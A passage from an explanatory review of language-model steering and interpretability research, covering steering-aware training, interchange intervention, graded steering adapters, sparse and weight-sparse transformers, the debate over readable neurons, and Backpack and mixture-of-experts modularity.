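The gate covers only the subtraction at the output layer. Adding the vector with a negative strength in earlier layers directly lowers and raises the same logits as plain subtraction, so it can still promote some unwanted tokens. An earlier demonstration by Guide Labs instead removed a concept's contribution inside the concept layer. Its example removed the concept for tenant and landlord law on a prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit. The published steering scores all measure amplification, so there is no comparable evidence of how well either form of suppression works.

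### Practising steering during training

Madsen and colleagues tried to repair steering during mid-training. The pretraining labels covered whole chunks of text, but steering acts on individual tokens, so the team prepared about 400 million tokens of text with a separate set of concept labels for each token. They masked some of the tokens, added a concept's vector at the masked positions labelled with that concept, and trained the model with two new losses:

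- The respond loss is the average of −log k over these positions, where k is the concept's activation. It falls from 2.30 to 0.11 as the activation rises from 0.1 to 0.9.
- The express loss is the average of −log p, where p is the total probability of the concept's characteristic words. If "olive", "feta" and similar words go from a total of 20% to 60%, it falls from 1.61 to 0.51.

The respond loss addresses the mismatch between detecting a concept and writing it. The team added the express loss because a concept can be fully active while its vector mostly promotes filler words. During this training, they kept the language-modelling loss on to keep the text coherent but switched off the other concept losses.

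Mid-training included four steering phases of 90 steps each, just after a short warm-up. Each phase was one pass through the token-level data, and together they made up about 1% of mid-training. To measure their effect, the researchers compared two shorter runs of 10 billion tokens that differed only in whether they included the phases.

| Model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
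| Short run without steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short run with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final model after full mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The steering phases mainly improved text quality. This supports the diagnosis, because training with injected vectors should help a model write better text when it receives one. However, the run without steering phases achieved about 40% of the improvement in the combined score, so the lack of such training was only part of the problem. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

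The final model had a lower quality score than the short run with steering phases. The two used different mixtures of text, which may explain the difference. The effect of the steering phases may also have faded, since all four came at the beginning of mid-training, the rest of mid-training contained no injections, and instruction tuning left out the steering losses. Spreading the phases across mid-training would be a simple way to test whether the effect faded.

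The final score of 1.148 is below the 1.156 for prompting. The prompting score comes from the earlier checkpoint, and Madsen and colleagues don't report one for the final model. Mid-training raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on MMLU and by 30 on grade-school mathematics, so the final model may well respond better to prompts too.

The steering phases used a single strength and injected a concept only where the original text already expressed it. For example, the vector for Mediterranean cooking went only into positions where the words expressed that concept. The benchmark used a neutral prompt and one concept at a time. Neither the steering phases nor the benchmark shows how the model responds when a user combines several concepts or steers against the existing text, such as turning a half-written tax guide towards cooking.

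### Practising corrections

Concept bottlenecks have a similar mismatch, because people correct concept values when they use these models but training usually includes no corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, put corrections into training. They started from concept embedding models, in which a correction selects one of a concept's two vectors. Each training step works as follows:

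1. Correct each concept with a probability of 25%, using its true label.
2. Let a small network choose further concepts to correct, one at a time, up to a limit of between two and six.
3. Predict the answer before and after these further corrections, and penalise errors in both predictions.

If T is the number of further corrections, the loss for the answer is

(error before + 1.1^T × error after) / (1 + 1.1^T)

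An error made after six corrections counts 1.77 times as much as one made before them. An earlier method also inserted random corrections but penalised errors equally no matter how many corrections the model had received. The full objective also includes a term for predicting the concepts and a term that trains the small network to pick the most helpful correction.

On five image tasks, the resulting models were more accurate after corrections than ordinary concept embedding models and standard bottlenecks. On bird species and celebrity faces, correcting about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, raised accuracy by about 10%. Without corrections, the best version was about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary embedding model on birds and at least as accurate on the other tasks.

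Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that their models responded more strongly to deliberately wrong corrections. They treat this as a risk, which it is when the goal is an accurate answer. But in steering, a user often wants to set a concept to a value that contradicts the input, and this result suggests that the training carries over to such edits. The training also increased leakage, probably because the loss rewards the model for storing extra information in the two vectors.

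The method prepares a model for interventions on combinations of concepts, because every training step corrects a different set. It doesn't cover concepts outside the fixed list. It also doesn't train the model on intermediate strengths, because corrections set a concept only to present or absent.

### Swapping hidden states between inputs

When an edit contradicts the input, the training data contain no correct answer for the edited state. Interchange intervention training gets one from a causal model, a small program that specifies how the output should depend on named variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, assign each variable to a part of the network's hidden state and then train the network in three steps:

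1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. In the base run, replace the part of the hidden state assigned to one variable with the same part from the source run.
3. Make the same swap in the program, and train the network to produce the program's answer.

Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes two hidden numbers, meant to represent the first and second input, and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1:

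first number = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

second number = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

| Run | First number | Second number | Sum | Network's answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false | false |
| Input (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false | false |
| First number from (1, 0), second from (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | false | true |

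The network is correct on all four possible inputs but wrong on this swap, which should combine a 1 with a 1. No input produces the hidden state (0.45, 0.50), so ordinary training would never correct the error. Before the new training, the network matched the program on 26 of 32 possible swaps. After a single update, it matched on all 32 and was still correct on ordinary inputs.

A larger experiment used grids of four handwritten digits. The digit in the top left determined which of the other three was the answer. The test grids had digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

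| Training method | Correct answers on test grids | Swaps that match the program |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Standard, plus labels for each part of the hidden state | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Standard, plus grids with swapped images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, with swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange, with swaps only within the same position | 0.1% | 16.9% |

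The training method in the second row resembles the concept loss in Steerling-8B, because it trains the network so that a linear classifier can read each digit from its assigned part of the hidden state. This did not change how the network responded to swaps. Training on labels alone can therefore produce a variable that people can read but cannot use to control the network.

The last two rows show that the network handled unfamiliar placements only when training also moved hidden states from one position to another, which created combinations missing from the training grids. On a navigation task with written commands, interchange training generalised less well. For unfamiliar colour combinations, the share of swaps that produced exactly the right sequence of actions rose from 44% to 71%, but for sequences longer than those in training it rose only from 0.3% to 4.8%.

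Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to judge how two sentences relate. With extra training examples, it answered every ordinary input correctly but still responded incorrectly to most swaps. Interchange training brought its accuracy on both close to 100%. A model's accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore poor evidence that its variables work as controls.

If the interchange loss reaches zero, the network is guaranteed to respond as the program does to every swap the loss covers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, notes that the result can depend on which parts of the network the designer assigns to which variables. A larger obstacle for language models is that the method needs a program that computes the right output after each swap. Such a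 program is easy to write for digits, but there is no single correct way to make a recipe more sarcastic. The express loss in Steerling-8B avoids this requirement by rewarding a list of characteristic words, a much looser target.

Researchers can also use swaps to improve the edit instead of the network. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a nonlinear map that converts hidden states into features, swaps the chosen features between two inputs, and converts the result back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tackles the off-distribution problem by adding a loss that pulls edited states towards naturally occurring ones, which the model already handles.

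### Learning intermediate strengths

Corrections and swaps set a concept to one of a few values, but a user may want a text to be only slightly formal. Training a model to do this requires a target for each strength. In image editing, *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) gives an existing model the strength of the edit as an extra numerical input, and a single model handles many kinds of edit. A language model takes only tokens as input, so there is no natural way to give it such a number.

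*DIAL* (2026), a paper from October, adds one through a small adapter that edits the hidden states at a single layer. The language model's own weights stay fixed. A user describes a concept or instruction in words and chooses a level α. The training targets come from the model's own predictions with and without the instruction in the prompt:

P at level α ∝ (P without instruction)^(1 − α) × (P with instruction)^α

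The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Level 0 gives the original model and level 1 the prompted one, while higher levels exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Suppose "olive" and "butter" are the only tokens, and an instruction to write about Mediterranean cooking raises the probability of "olive" from 27% to 73%. The target probability of "olive" is then 50% at level 0.5 and 95% at level 2.

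Computing these mixtures directly requires running the model twice for every token, so the adapter learns to imitate them in a single run. For each training example, the method picks a level between 0.5 and 2 and lets the steered model write a reply. The loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the steered model's predicted probability distribution differs from the target distribution at each token. Because the adapter trains on replies written under its own steering, it learns from the unusual states that its edits produce.

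At each token, the adapter uses the instruction and the 16 most recent edited states to compute a direction u of length 1 and a threshold t, which also depends on the level. If the hidden state already reaches the threshold along u, the adapter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it adds just enough to reach it:

h ← h + (t − u · h)u

A final step adjusts the length of the result. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector to every token's activation, even when the token already expresses the concept.

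The main test used Gemma-2-9B and 100 concepts absent from the adapter's training. As the level rose from 0.5 to 2, the concept score rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42. At level 1.5, it matched prompting's score of 1.29. Prompting the model to follow the instruction at a given numerical level did not produce such fine control. The overall scores below combine concept, fluency and how well the reply follows the user's request, so they aren't comparable with Steerling-8B's.

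| Method | Overall score on new concepts |
|---|---|
| Adapter, level 1 | 0.765 |
| Adapter, level 2 | 1.036 |
| Prompting | 1.060 |
| Direct mixture, level 2 | 1.115 |
| Prompting plus adapter, level 1 | 1.218 |

At level 1, the adapter is meant to match the prompted model, but it scores 0.765 and the prompted model scores 1.060. Users therefore have to choose a higher level to make up the difference. The adapter did best when combined with a prompt.

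A second version, trained on a broader set of instructions, also worked on seven personas not in its training data. On Gemma, a persona score out of 100 rose from 12.0 without instructions to 76.4 at level 1 and 91.4 at level 2, close to the 92.5 for prompting. It did less well on exact requirements, such as replying in a particular format, and at level 2 met all of them in 53.8% of test prompts, compared with 72.8% for prompting. High levels can still make replies less coherent. The training included no negative levels, so suppressing a concept remains untested.

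Training at several strengths seems to matter for ordinary steering vectors too. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that training vectors only at strength 1, as earlier work did, does not produce effective vectors. Its method instead trains each vector together with its strength. The steering phases for Steerling-8B also used only strength 1.

Some evidence suggests that graded controls can work together. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) tested seven-point sliders for attributes such as formality, with one, two or three attributes controlled at once. On 29 of 35 dimensions, a judge's ratings rose more steeply with the sliders than with prompts that stated the desired level as a number. A steep slope means that a slider strongly affects its own attribute, but it doesn't show that the slider leaves the other attributes unchanged.

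The adapter in *DIAL* responds to concepts it was not trained on, which Steerling-8B cannot do because its list of concepts is fixed. But the adapter recomputes its direction at every token and has no named variable that a person could read to see which concepts the model is using. The two approaches could be combined, because the mixed predictions need only a description of each concept, and Steerling-8B has one for all 33,732. The mixed predictions could give Steerling-8B's concept layer a target for every steering strength, whereas the express loss only pushes the probability of characteristic words as high as possible.

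## Making individual neurons and weights readable

A fixed list of concepts limits users to controlling what the designers thought of before training. Another family of designs names no concepts in advance. Training pushes the network to compute with few, separate parts, and people then look for what each part means, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B's unknown concepts. Researchers hope that a part with a single role will be easy to read and that changing it will affect little else, but they have tested readability much more thoroughly than control.

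### Why sparsity should reduce side effects

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each of the MLP's thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds that activation times a fixed output vector to the hidden state. The output vector is therefore much like a steering vector whose strength the model computes from the hidden state.

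Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one token, and weight sparsity means that each unit has few connections. Weight sparsity matters more for limiting side effects, because an edit spreads through connections. Raising a unit's activation directly changes the input of every unit it feeds, which might be four units instead of 2,000. The effect still widens with depth. If each unit feeds four others, the edit can reach 16 units after two steps and 1,024 after five.

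Connections can also cause errors that don't appear on ordinary text. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research notes from Anthropic, describes interference weights, which are strong connections between parts of a model that never interact on real data. They arise because superposition forces many concepts to share a small space. Suppose a neuron for Mediterranean cooking feeds a neuron for tax law with a weight of 2, and the tax neuron activates only when its input exceeds 3. The cooking neuron's usual activation is 1, so the tax neuron receives 2 and stays off. If a user raises the cooking neuron's activation to 2, the tax neuron receives 4 and turns on, and the model may start to mention tax returns in a recipe.

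Activation sparsity leaves such connections in place. It mainly helps people interpret the network, because a unit that is active on few texts is easier to name.

### Keeping only the largest activations

An early attempt, the softmax linear unit of 2022, changed the nonlinear function inside MLP neurons so that strong activations suppress weaker ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this increased the share of neurons that respond to one recognisable concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

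*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) imposes a stricter rule on the hidden state itself. In every layer except the last two, the model keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the state (0.4, 3.1, −2.0, 1.2) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 1.2). Some sparse autoencoders use this rule, so the hidden state has the same form as an autoencoder's features, and nobody has to train a second network to find them. This removes one source of variation, because autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features. Retraining the language model could still put a concept on a different unit.

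The rule phases in over the first fifth of training, as the numbers outside the top k shrink from full size to zero. This gradual change helped the models learn. The final models keep 64 numbers out of 1,024 or 2,048. The table compares them with ordinary models of the same depth, trained on the same 20 billion tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

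| 24-layer model | Width of hidden state | Perplexity on new text | ARC-Easy (science questions) | HellaSwag | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| TopK | 1,024 | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| TopK | 2,048 | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 35.1% |

The wider TopK model predicts text about as well as an ordinary model half its width. Takahashi and colleagues describe the wider models' differences in accuracy as "just a few points". This is true of LAMBADA, but on ARC-Easy the score halves, to not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

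The units became more selective. Each unit's activity was concentrated on fewer distinct tokens than in the ordinary models, and those tokens were closer in meaning. The drop in the number of tokens is partly automatic, because a unit that the rule sets to zero on most tokens can only be active on the others. Unit 894 came to respond to the word "work" in nearly every layer.

The evidence about steering is thin. Takahashi and colleagues chose selective units, labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most, and added a constant of between 5 and 30 to one unit at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time,". They show one continuation for each of four units, with no scores and no comparison with a steering vector in an ordinary model:

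- The "history" and "science" units gave readable text on the right subject.
- The "number" unit gave a string of number words.
- The "work" unit gave repetitive sentences about a power plant and an engine "being driven".

The examples show that a single unit can change the text, but not how often it has the intended effect or what else changes.

The top-k rule also creates a side effect, because switching on one unit can switch off another. Adding 10 to the first number in the example above gives (10.4, 3.1, −2.0, 1.2) before the rule applies and (10.4, 3.1, 0, 0) afterwards. The edit sets the fourth unit to zero, although that unit was not its target. With 64 units active, switching on one more removes only the weakest, which probably matters less.

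Codebook features, from 2023, are an earlier and more discrete version of the same idea. They use vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with entries from a fixed list, here the entries with the largest dot product with it. The model either uses an entry or doesn't, so a user can turn an entry on or off but can't adjust its strength. This would suit distinct categories, such as weekdays, better than concepts that vary by degree, such as sarcasm.

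### Keeping only a few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the weights sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. Training started with all the weights and reduced the number of nonzero ones over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also made the activations sparse, but less so, keeping about a quarter of them.

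To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could do the task while every other unit was frozen at its average activation. At equal loss on the task, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the units in the circuit badly damaged the model's performance, which shows that those units were necessary.

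The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections, and people can follow all of them. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

To edit these parts safely, a user would also need to know what else they do. The parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person could check the other 32 by hand. In a dense model, there would be thousands. But the number grows quickly as tasks get more complex. The six main parts of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and the less important parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

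The model's bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Long lists did cause this error, and they also caused it in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, although they tested it by changing the input rather than the units.

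In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the full models compute their answers. This can happen because the search for a circuit rewards a small set of units that does the task well, whether or not the full model does the task that way. This matters for steering because an edit that works in an unfaithful circuit, with everything else frozen, might do something different in the full model.

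The main obstacle is computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Even at this scale, some units in the harder tasks have several roles. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao values the method because it guarantees no interference weights. He sees having to train a new model as a drawback of the method, not its purpose.

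### Carrying an edit into a dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues train one as a readable counterpart to an existing dense model. They connect the two with bridges, which convert the hidden state of one model into the hidden state of the other before each attention block and each MLP. Training pushes the converted hidden states to match the real ones. It also runs hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge at some layer and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's.

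An edit then takes four steps:

1. Choose a unit in the sparse model that matters for the task and has a clear meaning.
2. Measure its activation on the current text and on a text with the opposite property, and take the difference.
3. Multiply that difference by the unit's vector in the bridge, which gives a change to the dense model's hidden state.
4. Add the change to the dense model at a strength between 0 and 1.

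Suppose the unit for quotation mark type has a value of 2 for double and −2 for single, and its vector in the bridge is (0.1, −0.3). Switching from double to single changes the unit by −4, so at full strength the bridge adds (−0.4, 1.2) to the dense model's hidden state.

Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model in two cases. In the first, the edit sharply raised the probability of a single quotation mark after a string that had opened with a double one. In the second, the model had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". Steering the relevant unit towards "while" raised the probability of the colon, though less steeply. They picked both units by hand and did not report how the edits affected other predictions.

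The dense model receives an ordinary steering vector, which passes through the same dense connections as any other. The bridge lets a user see where the vector comes from and what it should mean, but it can't limit the vector's side effects as sparse weights might.

### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, and the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore looked for weights that have one description across all the text a model might process. They set a single weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions describing those tokens. One function might say, for example, that the current token is "import" or "from". They scored each function with two tests:

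recovery = share of the damage that disappears when the weight returns only where the description applies

inverse = share of the damage that disappears when the weight returns only where it does not apply

Suppose a model's average loss is 2.300 and rises to 2.310 without the weight. If restoring the weight only at "import" and "from" brings the loss down to 2.301, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.309, the inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse at most 0.25. The inverse test rejects descriptions that are too narrow to cover the weight's other effects, and a separate rule rejects any that apply to more than half of all tokens.

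The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. To pass in the strictest column, a weight needs a good average score on ten new text samples, clearly above chance.

| Model | Weights | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
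| Pythia-70m | dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but left the four models in the same order. The strictest test supports a lower figure for sparse models than the abstract's 12 to 31%. But the method will miss some weights that have a clear role, because a Python function that looks at nearby tokens cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

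Each test changes the model by removing a weight. A good description predicts where the removal will matter, which is part of what a user needs to know before making an edit. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the description doesn't explain what the weight computes. A user who knows that a weight matters at "import" still doesn't know which words become more likely if they double it.

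### The claim that ordinary neurons are already readable

All of these designs assume that the neurons of an ordinary network are hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this is largely a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, helped establish the view he now rejects. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

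Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He added later architectural improvements, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after retraining. The result held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. Smaller models had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger models had a neuron for each kind of car.

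For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent oddities arise because a neuron starts with one meaning and expands to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

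If this is right, the case for special designs is weaker. Ordinary engineering would already have produced readable units, without the loss of accuracy in TopK models or the extra computation of weight-sparse ones. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model figures preliminary, and says the figures depend on how much importance to give weak activations and what counts as one job. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison can't show how much the neurons themselves improved. The InceptionV1 experiment separates architecture from the other causes more clearly, but only for an image classifier.

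The single-weight study found almost nothing readable in dense models, but this doesn't directly contradict the essay, because a neuron can have a clear overall role even if none of its thousands of incoming connections does. Pythia-70m is also a small, old model.

### Replies and further tests

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study from Goodfire, followed in November. The team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, replacing a deleted neuron's activations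 with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings were understood. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one aim of this research was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions that fit ordinary text may not hold in those situations, and the same concern applies to steering, which is often off-distribution.

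The most detailed reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how sparsity changes with model size by applying Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families. In Goodfire's own model, the required share rose from 7.8% to 12% when inneratom-ai included a sub-network that processes every token. These figures show that a readable neuron may be a very small part of what a large model does, but they don't refute the claim that most neurons have one main role, because they measure sparsity and not meaning.

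*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also supports the view that neurons are natural units. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate an MLP using sparse features, and the paper found that many of these features closely match single neurons. For those features, the matching neuron's activation alone predicted almost perfectly when the feature would be active.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The circuit sizes are not directly comparable with those reported by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who count connections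 rather than neurons.

### Steering with ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues also changed the neurons they had read. Changing about 100 of them was enough to control whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

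In a broader test from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*) used the output vectors of neurons as steering vectors. They chose the neurons using their descriptions and the texts that activated them, so they needed no labelled examples or training. These vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore an easy source of directions, but matching trained methods is a modest standard because steering vectors often fail on individual inputs or have side effects.

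Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, shows why a readable neuron can still be a poor control. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, the same neuron can play a role in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in texts about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its contribution is easy to understand in either context, but switching it off to make the model forget the password cracker would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

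They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them for related concepts. Editing one neuron may therefore have few side effects only because it has little effect at all, while editing hundreds also affects whatever else those neurons do. Ordinary training does not push a model to keep a concept in one place. Weight-sparse training could still have an advantage, because limiting a unit's connections makes the model less likely to spread one concept over several units. In OpenAI's small weight-sparse model, for example, a single neuron encodes the type of quotation mark.

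## Separating a model into modules that can be adjusted alone

The neuron that adds "John" in texts about both password cracking and the Gospel is readable but not modular. A part of a model is modular if people can change or remove it while the rest keeps working as before. Modules don't have to be readable. If a block of a million weights held everything a model knew about cooking and nothing else, switching it off would remove that knowledge without affecting the rest, even if nobody could explain any of the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that controlling a few critical mechanisms might be enough to make significant safety guarantees, without understanding the whole network.

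### Removing a part and measuring the rest

Researchers test for modularity by removing a part, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring both the ability it should hold and everything else. Suppose they remove a candidate module for cooking:

| Change in cooking accuracy | Change in other accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −30 points | −1 point | The part is a cooking module. |
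| −30 points | −25 points | Every subject needs the part. |
| −2 points | −1 point | The rest of the model also knows about cooking. |

Measuring only the target cannot distinguish the first two cases. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks neurons by their importance for each domain and sets the top 10% to zero. This sharply lowered scores on that domain's tasks, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons lowered them only slightly. The model therefore depends on those neurons for those tasks. But the experiment tested each reduced model only on the matching domain, and the removed sets included neurons that several domains share, so it doesn't show that the domains are separate.

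Keeping only the module shows whether it is sufficient for its task. Removing the module and then retraining the rest of the model on a few examples of the lost ability shows whether the removal deleted the ability or only hid it, since a hidden ability returns quickly.

### Sense vectors that stay the same in every text

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, made the smallest modules considered here. Their models store 16 vectors for every token in the vocabulary, called sense vectors, which are the same in every text. The model's final hidden state is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

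o = α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + … (over every sense of every word)

logit of y = o · W_y

Here each C is a sense vector and each α is its non-negative weight. A transformer computes the weights from the text, so context changes the weights but not the vectors themselves.

Suppose one sense of "nurse" has a dot product of 2 with the output row for "she" and −1 with the row for "he". In a text where the sense has weight 0.5, it adds 1 to the logit of "she" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "he", which multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by 4.5. Where it has weight 0.1, it multiplies them by only 1.35. Removing the sense removes exactly its contribution in each text. The transformer doesn't use the sense vectors to compute the weights, so the edit can't change the weights until the model has written something different.

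Hewitt and colleagues found by inspection that sense 10 of many words for professions carried a gender stereotype. They measured the bias on prompts such as "My CEO said that" by dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other, so an unbiased model would score 1.

| Model | Edit | Average bias ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 7.02 |
| Transformer | remove a gender direction from the profession's input vector | 6.72 |
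| Backpack | none | 4.34 |
| Backpack | set sense 10 of the profession to zero | 2.88 |
| Backpack | scale sense 10 by the best amount for each profession | 2.16 |

The edit worked much better than its counterpart in the comparison transformer, but removing sense 10 still left more than half of the Backpack's excess bias. Some of the remaining bias may come from the profession's other 15 senses. The transformer inside the Backpack also still receives the word "nurse" as input, so it can give more weight to senses of other words that make "she" more likely.

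In another edit, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the Apple component of each "MacBook" sense vector with a matching HP component. The model then wrote about the MacBook as though HP made it. One sample was fluent, but another referred oddly to a 15-year flood of laptops. The paper presents only samples, so the edit's success rate is unknown.

These modules belong to words rather than concepts, so someone who wants more sarcasm has no single module to adjust and would have to find related senses across the vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues automated this for topics by increasing the weights of all senses that favour words such as "arts" and "culture". This controlled the topic at least as well as an older, much slower method for transformers.

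Hewitt and colleagues' largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. It predicted web text as well as an ordinary 124-million-parameter transformer (perplexity 20.1 against 20.2) and did better at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). They were unable to train larger versions. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) extended the design to Chinese characters, and later work used it for editing models, but neither shows whether it would perform as well as ordinary transformers at today's model sizes. In their survey, Gao and colleagues write that a sum of fixed vectors may be too limited when senses interact nonlinearly.

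### Routing each token to a few experts

Mixture-of-experts models already consist of separate parts. Each layer replaces the usual MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router gives every expert a score for the current token. The model runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Designers adopted this arrangement to save computation, not to divide subjects among the experts.

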